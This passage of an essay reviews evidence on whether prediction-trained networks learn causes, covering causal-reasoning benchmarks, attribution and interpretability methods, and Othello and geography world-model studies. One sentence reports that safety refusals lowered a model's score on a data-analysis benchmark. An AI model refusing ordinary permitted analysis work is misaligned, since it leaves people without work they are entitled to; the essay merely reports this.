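*The Predictive-Causal Gap* (Liu, 2026), a single-author paper released in May, seems to reach a much more pessimistic conclusion. Liu argues that training a network to predict leads it away from causes, and that greater capacity cannot correct this. The main evidence is 2,695 training runs with a mean "causal fidelity" of 0.49 on a scale from 0 to 1. Only 2.5 percent scored above 0.70.

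Each run involves two numbers that change over time, *s* for the "system" and *e* for the "environment". A small network, the encoder, compresses them into a single number, and training rewards it if the next value of that number is easy to predict from the current one. Causal fidelity is the share of the encoder's sensitivity that goes to *s*:

|∂φ/∂*s*| / ( |∂φ/∂*s*| + |∂φ/∂*e*| ),

where φ is the encoder's output. A score of 0.49 therefore means that the typical encoder responded about equally to both numbers. It does not support Liu's summary that the best encoder tracks the environment rather than the system.

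The definition of "causal" is a bigger problem. In the paper's main worked example, the two numbers follow these rules:

- next *s* = 0.05*s* − 0.90*e* + noise
- next *e* = 0.98*e* + noise

Here the environment affects the system, but not the reverse. An encoder that tracks *e* tracks the main cause of the next *s*. Liu's own calculation supports this. The best encoder for predicting the next *s* relies almost entirely on *e* and has an error of 0.050, compared with 0.174 for an encoder that uses only *s*. Yet the better encoder's causal fidelity would be about 0.05, because the score measures how much an encoder relies on the variable that the modeller has labelled "system", whether or not that variable causes anything.

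The encoder also has only one output, so it must discard some information when it compresses two numbers into one. With two outputs, it could keep both. Networks in practical use have thousands of units per layer, so a result about what this encoder discards may not apply to them.

The training objective also rewards outputs that hardly vary. In the worked example, *s* and *e* have a correlation of about −0.97. The best encoder for predicting its own output adds them in nearly equal parts, so they mostly cancel. Its error is only 0.074, but the variance of its output is also about 0.074, and the prediction explains only about 0.2 percent of that variance. The encoder also gives slightly more weight to *s*, which contradicts the theorem the example is supposed to prove.

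The neural encoders could lower their error further by shrinking their output towards a constant, and Liu describes no safeguard against this. Shrinkage may be why their error was 99.3 percent lower than that of the best linear encoder. The results table raises further doubt because some of the settings it lists as having the highest fidelity break the stability condition Liu states for the experiment.

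Liu also trained recurrent networks, which carry information forward in time, on a more complicated system. By one measure, the environment dominated 55 percent of the networks that predicted both variables and 24 percent of those that predicted only the system. Liu calls this signal weak in the supplement. With a slightly stricter threshold, the environment dominated one of the 51 networks that predicted both variables and none of the 49 that predicted only the system.

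Liu puts more weight on a test in which the environment's behaviour changed. The first group's median error rose 1.82-fold, while the second group's stayed the same. But the test doubled the noise in *e*, which made *e* harder to predict. With the paper's settings, a perfect predictor's error would rise 1.92-fold if it predicted both variables and would not rise if it predicted only *s*. The added noise is therefore enough to explain the result, whether or not either group learned about causes.

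A loss that rewards predicting everything still doesn't distinguish the variables people care about from the rest, so a network with limited capacity may keep the wrong ones. This is a good reason to choose prediction targets carefully, but it doesn't show that prediction leads networks away from causes. Networks trained to predict orbits are a fairer test of that claim.

Nam, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) use the word "causal" more cautiously in *Causal-JEPA*. They trained a network on videos of colliding objects, hiding the recent states of some objects so that the network had to infer them from the others. "Causal" here means that the network's predictions rely on dependencies that run forward in time and stay stable when objects are hidden, and the researchers say they do not claim to have identified true causes. Hiding four objects raised accuracy on counterfactual questions about the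 videos from 47.7 to 68.8 percent. The answers came from a second network trained on the predicted motions and a set of questions, so watching alone did not produce them.

### Reading about experiments

The table of coin tosses contains no record of anyone setting a coin by hand, but the text that language models learn from is full of reports of people changing things and seeing what happened, from drug trials to recipes. A language model can therefore learn about interventions by observing descriptions of them, just as students can learn that smoking causes cancer without running a trial.

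Zečević and colleagues build on this fact when they conjecture that language models are "causal parrots", which recite causal knowledge from their training text. On their account, causal statements are themselves data, with regularities that a model can learn like any others. The model can then answer a question about an intervention purely by associating words.

The argument gives a possible source for a model's causal knowledge, but that source alone doesn't distinguish models from people, who also learn most causal facts by being told. A better test is whether a model can handle a causal system that nobody has written about, because a model that only parrots causal claims from text should fail.

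Early evidence was mixed. In *Causal Reasoning and Large Language Models*, Kıcıman, Ness and colleagues (2023) gave OpenAI's GPT-4 the names of two quantities, such as altitude and temperature, and asked which causes the other. It was right 97 percent of the time, 13 points better than the best earlier algorithms, which worked from measurements. However, anyone who knows some geography could answer from the names alone, and the researchers found that the model could reproduce part of the test set from memory. We should therefore expect high scores on this test even if the parrot argument is right.

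Other tests removed such help. Jin, Liu and colleagues' Corr2Cause, introduced in *Can large language models infer causation from correlation?*, uses variables with names like A, B and C. A typical question states that A and B are each correlated with C but not with each other, and asks whether some causal claim follows. This is the puzzle of the rain, the sprinkler and the wet grass without the familiar words. All 17 models they tested scored close to chance. *Causal Reasoning in Pieces* (2025) recounts that extra training on the task produced high scores, but that the scores fell after changes such as renaming the variables, apparently because the models had learned shortcuts.

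CLadder, a test by Jin, Chen and colleagues (2023), has about 10,000 yes-or-no questions across all three of Pearl's levels. Each describes a small causal model with its probabilities, and some of the models contradict common sense or use made-up words. GPT-4 answered 62 percent correctly, and 70 percent when the researchers prompted it to work through the steps of a formal causal analysis. Guessing would score about 50 percent, so GPT-4 showed only modest skill.

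In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) asked whether a learner can learn to experiment just by watching. They trained agents to imitate an expert that first tried out interventions and then used the results to reach a goal. When the agents could act for themselves, they discovered and used causal links that had never appeared in their training data. Language models could also carry on such a strategy when prompted with a few worked examples and explanations.

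This is consistent with the hierarchy theorem, since the agents watched somebody intervene and could later intervene themselves. It shows how much a passive learner can gain from a record of someone else's interventions. Given the two coins, such a learner could know to turn X over and look at Y, even though it would not yet know which coin was the cause.

### How newer models do

The models in those tests are now several generations old. Developers have since trained "reasoning models", which work through a problem at length before they answer. *Causal Reasoning in Pieces* tested two early ones, OpenAI's o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, on Corr2Cause and found they did better than conventional models.

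Progress was uneven at first. *Causes in neuron diagrams, and testing causal reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) tested language models on 25 puzzles of a kind philosophers use to test theories of causation. In one, event C sets off a chain that leads to E, and also blocks a second chain by which event A would have led to E. Philosophers usually say that C caused E, even though E would have happened without C. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking got 14 puzzles fully right and 2 wrong, while o3-mini got 2 fully right and 12 wrong.

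A much harder test, *CausalDS* (2026) by Leban, Saarinen and Sun, tests models as data analysts. A program generates a causal model and simulated data from it, and a language model writes a story that describes the causal structure. The model under test reads the story, writes code to analyse the data, and answers questions at all three of Pearl's levels. In one scene, farmers decide whether to irrigate partly based on how permeable the soil is, and permeability also affects erosion. Nobody has recorded permeability, so adjusting for the recorded variables cannot remove the confounding.

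Some questions can't be answered from the data and the story, and the correct response is to say so. A model that reported associations as effects would get these questions wrong.

Leban and colleagues ran each model three times on an exam of 100 tasks. These are some of the average scores on the 34 or so tasks marked simply right or wrong:

| Model | Passed |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 81.4% |
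| GPT-5.5 | 81.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 78.7% |
| GLM 5.3 | 72.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68.6% |

Safety refusals affected Claude Fable 5.1's score, so it may understate what the model can do. There are so few tasks that one more right answer adds about three points, so small differences between models mean little. GPT-6 Astra's lead is too large to dismiss for that reason. It passed all of these tasks at least once and 94 percent of them in all three runs.

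These scores are hard to explain as recitation of causal facts. The causal models and the data are new, so no text could contain the numerical answers. Some stories use familiar pairs of causes and effects, which might have let a model guess the structure, but the results were stable when Leban and colleagues changed only the stories and variable names. A model could still be recalling the textbook method for deciding when an effect can be estimated. If so, it is applying a general method to a new case, as a trained statistician does.

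The test does not show that a model can get causes from correlations alone. The story states which variables affect which, which gives the model the kind of assumption that the hierarchy theorem requires, and the model has to combine it with the data. The stories are also plausible and come from real fields, so common sense seldom conflicts with the right answer. In Ding and Zhang's questions the two do conflict, and the models' answers were close to chance. Success on *CausalDS* therefore does not show how well the same models would follow a stated causal structure that contradicts what they have read.

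## Do explanation methods show what a network relies on?

A test such as *CausalDS* can show that a model's answers are right, but not what produced them. To find that out, researchers have to study causes and effects within the model. Some methods need only the model's inputs and outputs, while others use its weights or change its internal activity. Whether it is true that nobody can inspect a network depends on how well these methods work.

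### Deleting words to see what changes

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which explains a single prediction by fitting a simple model to the classifier's behaviour near that input. Suppose a classifier has labelled a message "atheism" and not "Christianity". The procedure has four steps:

1. Make thousands of copies of the message, each with a random selection of words deleted.
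2. Run the classifier on every copy and record the probability it gives to "atheism".
3. Give each copy a weight, which is larger the more closely the copy resembles the original.
4. Fit a weighted sum that predicts the recorded probabilities from which words are present, using only a handful of words.

In symbols, the last step looks for the simple model *g* that minimises

Σ π(*z*) (*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*))²,

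where *z* runs over the copies, *f* is the classifier and π(*z*) is the weight of a copy. The words with the largest coefficients in *g* are the explanation.

Ribeiro and colleagues tried this on a classifier that labeled 94 percent of the test messages correctly. It was not a deep network, but LIME works the same way on any model. LIME attributed one of the classifier's predictions partly to the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" occurred in 22 percent of the training messages, and 99 percent of those were in the atheism class. The classifier had learned a shortcut that ordinary testing did not reveal.

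A weighted sum may fit badly if the classifier behaves erratically even close to the input. The pieces the researcher deletes may also be the wrong ones. For example, no list of image patches can explain a model that labels sepia photographs "retro", because the tint belongs to the whole picture. Users can at least measure how well *g* fits. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) adds that sampling the copies at random also creates uncertainty.

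### Dividing the credit

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its members. Here the "winnings" are the difference between the model's output for one input and its average output, and the team members are the input's features. Imagine revealing the features to the model one at a time. Each feature's share is the change in output when it is revealed, averaged over every possible order:

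φᵢ = Σ [ *g*(*T* ∪ {*i*}) − *g*(*T*) ] / ( *n* · C(*n* − 1, |*T*|) ).

The sum runs over every group *T* of features that leaves out feature *i*. There are *n* features, C(*n* − 1, |*T*|) is the number of such groups of the same size as *T*, and *g*(*T*) is the model's output when given only the features in *T*, minus its average output.

A model can't run with inputs missing, so someone has to choose values to fill the gaps. A small example shows how much this choice matters. The model *f* = *x*₁ ignores its other input, *x*₂. Both features have a mean of zero, and *x*₂ always equals *x*₁ in the data. The task is to explain the model's output when *x*₁ = *x*₂ = 6.

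| Known features | Output if gaps are filled from what is observed | Output if known features are set by intervention |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| *x*₁ | 6 | 6 |
| *x*₂ | 6 | 0 |
| both | 6 | 6 |

The two columns differ only when *x*₂ alone is known. Anyone who observes that *x*₂ is 6 can infer that *x*₁ is also 6, so the expected output is 6. But setting *x*₂ to 6 directly doesn't affect *x*₁, which still averages 0, so the expected output is 0. With the observed filling, the credit for *x*₂ is ½(6 − 0) + ½(6 − 6) = 3, and *x*₁ also gets 3. With intervention, *x*₁ gets 6 and *x*₂ gets 0.

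Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) use a similar example in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* to argue for intervention, because a feature that the model ignores should get no credit. Lundberg and Lee, who developed the popular SHAP software for such values, had defined them with observed filling and used the interventional version as a convenient approximation, but Janzing and colleagues think the interventional version is the correct one.

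*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) argues that the choice depends on the application. The even split shows which features carry information about the output, while the uneven split shows which inputs affect the output when somebody changes them. A bank that wants to know what its own software does therefore needs the uneven split.

Neither answer shows what *x*₁ does in the world. Janzing and colleagues distinguish a property of a real object from the number entered into the model, and only the number causes the output. In the vocabulary predictor, height would get all the credit either way, even though it has no effect on real children's vocabulary. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) describes a version that accounts for real causal relations, but the user has to supply them.

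### Maps that look right

Researchers with access to the weights can use a faster method. In training, back-propagation calculates how the loss depends on each weight, but it can also calculate how an output depends on each pixel. A saliency map shows the result as a picture, with the most influential pixels brightest. One variant, Integrated Gradients, adds up these sensitivities along a path from a baseline, such as a black image, to the real image. Another, Guided Backpropagation, discards negative values during the backward pass, which gives cleaner pictures.

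For years people judged these maps largely by whether they looked sensible. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested whether the maps depended on the network at all. One test replaced the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output back, and compared the maps before and after. The other trained a new network on shuffled labels until it had memorised over 95 percent of them. That network had learned nothing about the true labels, so its maps should have looked different from the original network's.

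Plain gradient maps changed in both tests. Guided Backpropagation maps hardly changed when the weights became random, so they would not help find a fault in those weights. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple image filter that involves no network. In Integrated Gradients maps, the outline of a bird remained visible after much of the network had been randomised, but the pattern of pixels counting for and against the label was scrambled almost at once.

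*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that whether a method passes the checks depends on the images used. When the images contained several objects but only one determined the label, Guided Backpropagation highlighted the right object and passed. Its earlier failure therefore doesn't prove that it is always useless. Passing is also weak evidence that a method works, since a map can depend on the network's weights and still be misleading.

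### When attributions are no better than guessing

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a more general limit. The theorem covers methods with two properties that Shapley values and Integrated Gradients share. First, the attributions add up to the model's output minus its average output. Second, if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature gets the credit it would get if its function were the whole model.

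Suppose a lender's model scores applicants on income alone. If the average score is 0.5 and one applicant scores 0.7, income must account for the whole difference, so its attribution is 0.2. The attribution would be the same whether a slightly higher income increased the score, lowered it or left it unchanged. It compares the applicant with the average, so it doesn't show how a small raise would affect the score.

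The theorem extends this to any class of models rich enough to include ordinary neural networks. In the worst case, using such attributions to decide how a model responds to nearby changes gives no better combination of hits and false alarms than guessing at random. The attributions are calculated correctly, but they don't measure how the model responds to those changes.

A worst case might be rare, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments on five tabular and three image datasets. They trained ten networks on each dataset and used 20 examples per network to test whether explanation methods could predict if raising a feature would raise the output, and if the output was sensitive to the feature at all. Shapley values and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every test. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method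 did well on images. The image test was severe because it treated each pixel as a separate feature.

Their alternative is to change the input many times and record what the model does. For ten pixels where a watermark might appear, about 20,000 runs would detect a sensitivity of a given size more than 90 percent of the time, with no false alarms, provided the output can't change too abruptly. This takes a lot of computation, but it tests the model's sensitivity directly.

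*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) contains a computer-checked proof that no ranking of strongly correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete. The copied feature suggests why. The models *f* = *x*₁ and *f* = *x*₂ make identical predictions on the data, and training could produce either. A faithful ranking puts *x*₁ first for one model and *x*₂ first for the other, so it can change from one training run to the next. It can be stable only if it leaves the two features unranked, which makes it incomplete.

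*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) computed Shapley values for 116 features of a language model's internal activity, then compared them with the measured effect of altering each feature. The correlation was 0.256 for the size of the effect and −0.054, indistinguishable from zero, for whether the feature pushed the output up or down.

### Rudin's alternative

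Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that courts and hospitals should use models people can understand instead of explaining black boxes. An explanation that matched the black box perfectly would make the black box unnecessary. Any other explanation is wrong somewhere, and users can't tell where.

Even an explanation that predicts the outputs well may use the wrong features. COMPAS is a commercial system that US courts use to estimate how likely someone is to be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to its scores, found that race had a nonzero weight, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may depend only on features such as age and criminal history, which are correlated with race. As with the copied feature, the simple model could then use race to predict the scores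 even if COMPAS does not use it.

Rudin argues that saliency maps show which parts of an image a network uses but not how it uses them. For one picture, a network's map of the evidence for a Siberian husky was almost the same as its map of the evidence for a transverse flute.

Rudin also denies that readable models must be less accurate. A model with three rules, based only on age and the number of past crimes, predicts rearrest about as well as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 inputs. If staff mistype one entry in a hundred, over half of COMPAS questionnaires will contain an error. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York's electricity grid, the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1 percent, but being able to read the model helped the team find and correct mistakes in the data.

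This evidence is strong for tables of meaningful quantities such as age or number of arrests. It is weaker for photographs and text. Rudin accepts that deep learning has large advantages in vision and that interpretability is harder to define for these kinds of data. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) extends the programme to language models. It requires an explanation to predict the effects of interventions, and the model to have been trained on that kind of intervention. If an explanation depends on hiding words, for example, the model must have been trained on text with hidden words. Methods such as LIME do not require this, so a network may react strangely to altered text that is unlike anything in its training data.

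Other philosophers and researchers defend explanations added afterwards. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) does so, though it reports that pessimism about them now prevails in medicine and beyond. The LIME explanation that picked out the word "Posting" supports a modest defence. An approximate explanation can be useful if it suggests something to check, and anyone can delete "Posting" from a message and see whether the classification changes. A judge who has to justify a sentence can't treat an explanation as only a suggestion, so Rudin's argument still largely holds in sentencing.

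### Why a probe can mislead

None of these methods identifies the steps between input and output. Mechanistic interpretability tries to do so, and often starts with probes. A probe can read the right answer from a model that then gives the wrong one, as Ding and Zhang found with causal questions.

A probe can also recover information that the network never needed. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) describes networks trained on artificial tasks in which some property of the input was irrelevant. Probes could still predict that property well above chance, even when it varied randomly. The loss doesn't reward a network for discarding information, so much of the information in the input may persist into the upper layers. Smaller networks, which have less capacity, kept less of the irrelevant information.

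Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, give an extreme case as a thought experiment. A language model has an added unit that records whether the subject of a sentence is male or female, but the unit's output is connected to nothing. A probe would read gender from this unit perfectly, even though removing it would not change the model's text.

The same caution applies to the millions of interpretable features that companies report. Researchers usually find them with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that describes each pattern of activity in the first as a combination of a few entries from a long list. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied this method to language models with random weights, which had learned nothing. In many settings, the features got interpretability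 scores similar to those of features from trained models.

### Swapping activity between runs

An internal intervention tests whether the network uses the information. In its commonest form, activation patching, researchers overwrite part of a network's activity with activity saved from a run on another input, as Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, define it. *PatchLens* (2026) gives an example with three runs:

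1. Run the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in", which it completes with "Paris", and save its activity.
2. Run it on "The Colosseum is in", which it completes with "Rome".
3. Run the Colosseum prompt again, but at one layer and one word, replace the activity with what was saved from the Eiffel Tower run.

If the answer shifts towards "Paris", that activity was enough to change it. Patching is a do-operation inside the network, so an earlier layer that drives both the activity and the output can't explain the shift. Overwriting Sutter and colleagues' disconnected unit would have no effect, so patching avoids the probe's error. Studies of networks trained on the board game Othello combine probing and patching for this reason.

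The choice of replacement matters, as the filling did for Shapley values. In a demonstration by the company Goodfire, a large language model answered a riddle about *The Lion King* with "Scar". After researchers removed 18 units, it answered "Simba", and the probability of "Scar" was 0.24. Removing 18 random units left that probability at 0.91. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) calls this a genuine causal experiment but shows, with smaller models, how a similar one can mislead.

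Yavuz gave a model two-choice questions about capital cities and found 12 units that seemed to matter. Setting them to zero cut the model's preference for the right answer by 27 percent, while zeroing random units did almost nothing. But replacing the 12 units' activity with their activity from questions about other capitals hardly changed the answers, because the units had nearly the same values for every question. Zeroing them had removed a constant that the model needs, and neither test showed that the units hold information about particular capitals.

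### Testing a proposed recipe

Patching can show that some activity affects a network's output without showing what that activity represents. Causal abstraction goes further by comparing the network with a simpler causal model of how it might do the task.

Suppose a network adds three numbers, and someone proposes that it first computes *S* = *a* + *b* and then adds *c*. For the inputs 1, 2 and 3, *S* is 3 and the answer is 6. For 4, 5 and 6, *S* is 9. If this 9 replaces *S* in the first calculation, the simple model gives 9 + 3 = 12. Researchers then copy the activity that supposedly encodes *S* from the network's run on 4, 5 and 6 into its run on 1, 2 and 3. If the network also answers 12, it passes for that pair of inputs. They repeat this for many pairs and report the share that match. At 100 percent, *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) says that the simple model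 exactly abstracts the network.

*S* is hard to locate because it may be spread over thousands of units, so researchers train a translation between the network's activity and the variables of the simple model. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if this translation can be arbitrarily complicated, then under mild assumptions any network matches any algorithm. The paper demonstrates this with a standard task in which a model must complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Language models with random weights scored 100 percent for matching an algorithm for the task, even though they couldn't do the task itself, so the translation must have supplied the structure.

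Most researchers allow only linear translations, which rules out that result. But *Parasite Features* shows that linear translations can also give misleading results. In the earlier example, one unit records gender but has no effect. The same model will have another direction in its activity that makes the next verb singular or plural. A linear translation can combine the two, reading gender from the unit and writing the result into the verb direction. Swapping in activity along this combined direction from a sentence about a woman changes "the man next to the counter is" to "are". The network then passes a test for a grammatical rule it doesn't follow. Sutter and colleagues found such spurious features in trained language models, in grammatical agreement and two-digit addition.

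Internal interventions can still be useful despite these results. The intervention did change the verb, but that doesn't show that the network normally produces the verb in the same way.

### More than one right explanation

Even after a careful test, several explanations may still fit. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three units to compute "exclusive or", which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. There are several ways to compute this. One is to check that at least one input is 1 but not both. Another is to check whether the first is 1 and the second is 0, or the reverse.

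In a network small enough to search exhaustively, Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits, parts of the network that each gave every right answer with the rest removed. Each circuit had, on average, about 536 consistent interpretations in terms of logical steps. They also worked in the other direction, starting from two algorithms, and found that both matched the network perfectly, in 159 ways altogether. Larger networks had more explanations, while networks that had to learn several tasks at once had fewer, perhaps because they had less spare capacity.

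Large models also have this problem. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched OpenAI's early language model GPT-2 for circuits that complete the sentences about Mary and John, penalizing the reuse of connections already found. Two circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 connections, each scored 100 percent on their own but shared only 96 connections.

The test was easy in one respect, because the circuit only had to score the right name above the wrong one. When the researchers removed the first circuit and kept everything else, accuracy fell to 46 percent, even though 1,193 of the second circuit's connections remained. The connections the two circuits share may be essential, or the second circuit may succeed only when the rest of the network is removed. Either way, the whole network may do the task differently from a circuit that works alone.

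Other differences between circuits come from the search. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five language models for copying a sequence of tokens, using common tokens for some circuits and rare tokens for others. Circuits found with one kind of token also worked on the other, though they looked different, as if the models handled rare tokens separately. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most of the circuits gave at least 99 percent of the performance. Repeating the search under the same conditions also produced different circuits. In a separate check on small networks built to use two different rules, the same method did detect the difference.

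Some of the redundancy is real. In a second study, Yavuz copied the activity of 12 units from the question "Who is the main character of The Lion King?" into the riddle, and did the same for other two-step questions. This usually made the model give the intermediate answer, such as "Simba", while copying random units never did. In 17 of the 28 cases where copying the full group changed the model's preferred answer, two sets with no units in common could each change it alone. This happened mostly when the model's confidence in its original answer had been lower.

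Lists of features also vary between training runs. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained sparse autoencoders on the same model and data, changing only the random starting point. Autoencoders with 131,000 features each had only 30 percent of them in common. Paulo and Belrose conclude that such a list is a useful way to divide up a network's activity, not an inventory of what the network uses.

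How much this matters depends on what people want from an explanation. Lagrange's and Hamilton's formulations of classical mechanics start from different basic quantities but make the same predictions. Méloux and colleagues suggest that explanations of networks might coexist in the same way, if people only need to predict and control the output. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) argues that explanations can't be unique, because they depend on the chosen level of detail. But two explanations that fit every test so far may predict different outputs for an untried input, and a safety engineer would need to know which is right.

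### Can anybody inspect a network?

People can now inspect networks, at least in part. A hospital that suspects its network relies on the text markers on X-rays can alter the markers and count how often the diagnosis changes. Researchers with access to the weights can also find and overwrite internal activity that carries the markers' influence. Both are ordinary experiments, and their results don't depend on understanding the rest of the network.

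Researchers can run these experiments only after they suspect that a network relies on a particular feature. LIME and sparse autoencoders can suggest features to test, but neither gives a complete list, and the features they suggest may change with the random seed. Caruana's worry about what else the pneumonia network had learned therefore still applies to large models.

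## Do networks represent the states behind their data?

To test whether a network represents something, researchers must know what to look for. Nobody can list everything that produced a photograph or an ordinary text. Board games are easier because every game record comes from a board and a short set of rules. Researchers can train a network on only the records and check whether it has reconstructed the board.

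Such a board would be part of a world model, an internal representation of the states and rules that produced the data, which the network uses to make its predictions. World models vary in power. *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, an essay by the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, describes a scale proposed by Jacob Andreas of MIT, using the solar system as an example. A look-up table only stores answers to a fixed set of questions. A map shows where the planets are, and an orrery, a model with moving parts, also shows where they will be tomorrow. A simulator that includes gravity can calculate what would happen if the Sun were five percent heavier.

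### A game record without a board

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. A move is legal only if it traps at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour. A game record lists only the squares played, such as E3, not the colours of the discs or which ones were trapped.

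In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer to predict the next move in such lists, treating each of the 60 playable squares as a word. They didn't give it the rules or tell it which squares were neighbours. One version learned from 20 million games of random legal moves, and another from about 140,000 championship games.

In new games, the top prediction of the version trained on random moves was illegal 0.01 percent of the time, compared with 5.17 percent for the championship version and 93.29 percent for an untrained network. To check for memorisation, the researchers removed every training game that began with C5, one of the four possible openings, and retrained the network. The error rate was still only 0.02 percent.

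They then trained probes to read from the network's activity whether each square was empty, black or white. Linear probes, which can only add up weighted values, were wrong at least 20 percent of the time at every layer. They were wrong about 27 percent of the time on a network with random weights, so training the network had made little difference to their accuracy. Nonlinear probes were wrong 1.7 percent of the time at the best layer, compared with about 25 percent on the random network.

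### Why changing the board matters more than reading it

The probe's success doesn't rule out that the network learned only associations. The list of moves is a confounder because it determines both the board and the network's predictions, so the encoded board might not affect those predictions.

To test this, Li and colleagues gave the network part of a game, paused the calculation at a middle layer, and adjusted the activity there until the probe gave a different colour for one disc. Then they let the calculation continue. Because later layers partly undid the change, the team repeated the adjustment at each one.

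If the altered board allowed ten legal moves, they took the network's ten most likely predictions and counted the illegal moves among them plus the legal moves they missed. Judged against the altered board, the predictions averaged 2.68 errors without the edit and 0.12 with it. In a second set of 1,000 cases, no legal game could reach the altered boards, and the average fell from 2.59 errors to 0.06.

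The list of moves was the same before and after each edit, so a network that relied only on associations between lists and next moves would have made the same predictions. The network could not have learned from any game what usually comes next on the unreachable boards, yet its predictions for them also followed the rules of Othello. This is strong evidence against the claim that a network trained only to predict must learn only associations in its data.

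Strictly, the edit shows what causes the network's output. It is also evidence about whether the network represents the world, because changing the encoded disc affected the predictions in nearly the same way that changing a real disc would affect the legal moves. This result is consistent with the causal hierarchy theorem. Many functions fit all the legal games equally well but disagree about impossible boards. The data don't determine which of these functions the network learns, so its design or training must have done so.

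### Mine and yours

The linear probes had failed because they were trained to read whether a disc was black or white. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, instead trained linear probes to read whether a disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent. These were 99.6 percent accurate at the best layer, compared with 75 percent for the black-and-white probes.

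Simple algebra shows why the labels matter. Let *t* be +1 if black is to move and −1 if white is. Let *r* be +1 if a disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. The disc's colour is then the product *tr*, which is +1 for black and −1 for white. A weighted sum can recover *r* if the network encodes it, but no weighted sum of *t* and *r* gives their product.

This also made editing simpler. Nanda and colleagues changed the owner of a disc by adding a fixed direction to the activity at each layer. They could also erase a disc by pushing the activity towards "empty".

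| Edit | Errors without the edit | Errors with the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Change a disc's colour, reachable boards (Li and colleagues) | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Change a disc's colour, unreachable boards (Li and colleagues) | 2.59 | 0.06 |
| Change a disc's owner by adding a direction (Nanda and colleagues) | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| Erase a disc by adding a direction (Nanda and colleagues) | 2.73 | 0.02 |

Sutter and colleagues' work on parasite features is a reason for caution, since an edit can produce the expected output by a route the network does not normally use. That is less plausible here because the direction for "E6 is mine" is the same in every game, while the moves that become legal depend on the other discs. Later layers have to combine the edited square with the rest of the board to get those moves right.

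The finding extends beyond one small network. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) tested seven language models, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and recovered the board layout with up to 99 percent accuracy. The board can be read from many kinds of network, though this doesn't show that they all use that information.

### Places and dates in a language model

A network trained only on Othello has little to represent besides the game. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, looked for similar structure in Llama 2, a family of language models trained on ordinary text. They gave the models the names of almost 40,000 places around the world and trained linear probes to read each place's latitude and longitude from the models' activity. They also probed for the dates of people's deaths, works of art and news headlines.

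They scored the probes by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average. In the largest model, the score was 0.91 for places around the world and 0.86 for places in the United States, but only 0.36 for places within New York City. For dates, it ranged from 0.75 for headlines to 0.89 for songs, films and books. Nonlinear probes did hardly any better.

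Gurnee and Tegmark noticed that a model could score well without a map. If it encoded only which country each place is in, a probe could learn where the countries are from its own training examples, put every French town in the middle of France, and be roughly right. So they trained probes with whole countries left out. For each place, they measured error as the share of places that the probe put closer to that place's true location than it put the place itself. Random guesses would give an error of 0.5. The error rose from 0.07 to 0.16 for the left-out countries, which the probes tended to put in the right direction but at the wrong distance. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence that the model itself had learned the geography.

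They also found individual units that responded to location or date, and tested whether the model used them. Fixing one such unit at different values changed the model's predictions of the decade in which a song, a film and a book had appeared. Switching off another unit made the word "Europe" about seven times less likely at the end of a phrase about Mount Etna. This was the most affected passage, so the typical effect was smaller.

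### Marcus's objection

In a reply to the paper, Marcus accepted the results but denied that they revealed a world model, because "correlations aren't causal, semantic models". The probe had placed some North American cities in the Atlantic, a mistake no competent person would make. He added that researchers had already extracted rough geography from text with much simpler methods in 2009 and 2017. Cities that appear together in sentences about Texas, for example, are likely to be near each other.

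Marcus's collaborator Ernie Davis proposed asking the model for the distance between a city that the probe puts in the ocean and a city that it places correctly. If the answer doesn't reflect the wrong position, the model isn't using the supposed map. Davis strongly expected the model to fail this test. Marcus also conjectured that a chatbot could not reliably say how many white bishops were left 37 moves into a chess game.

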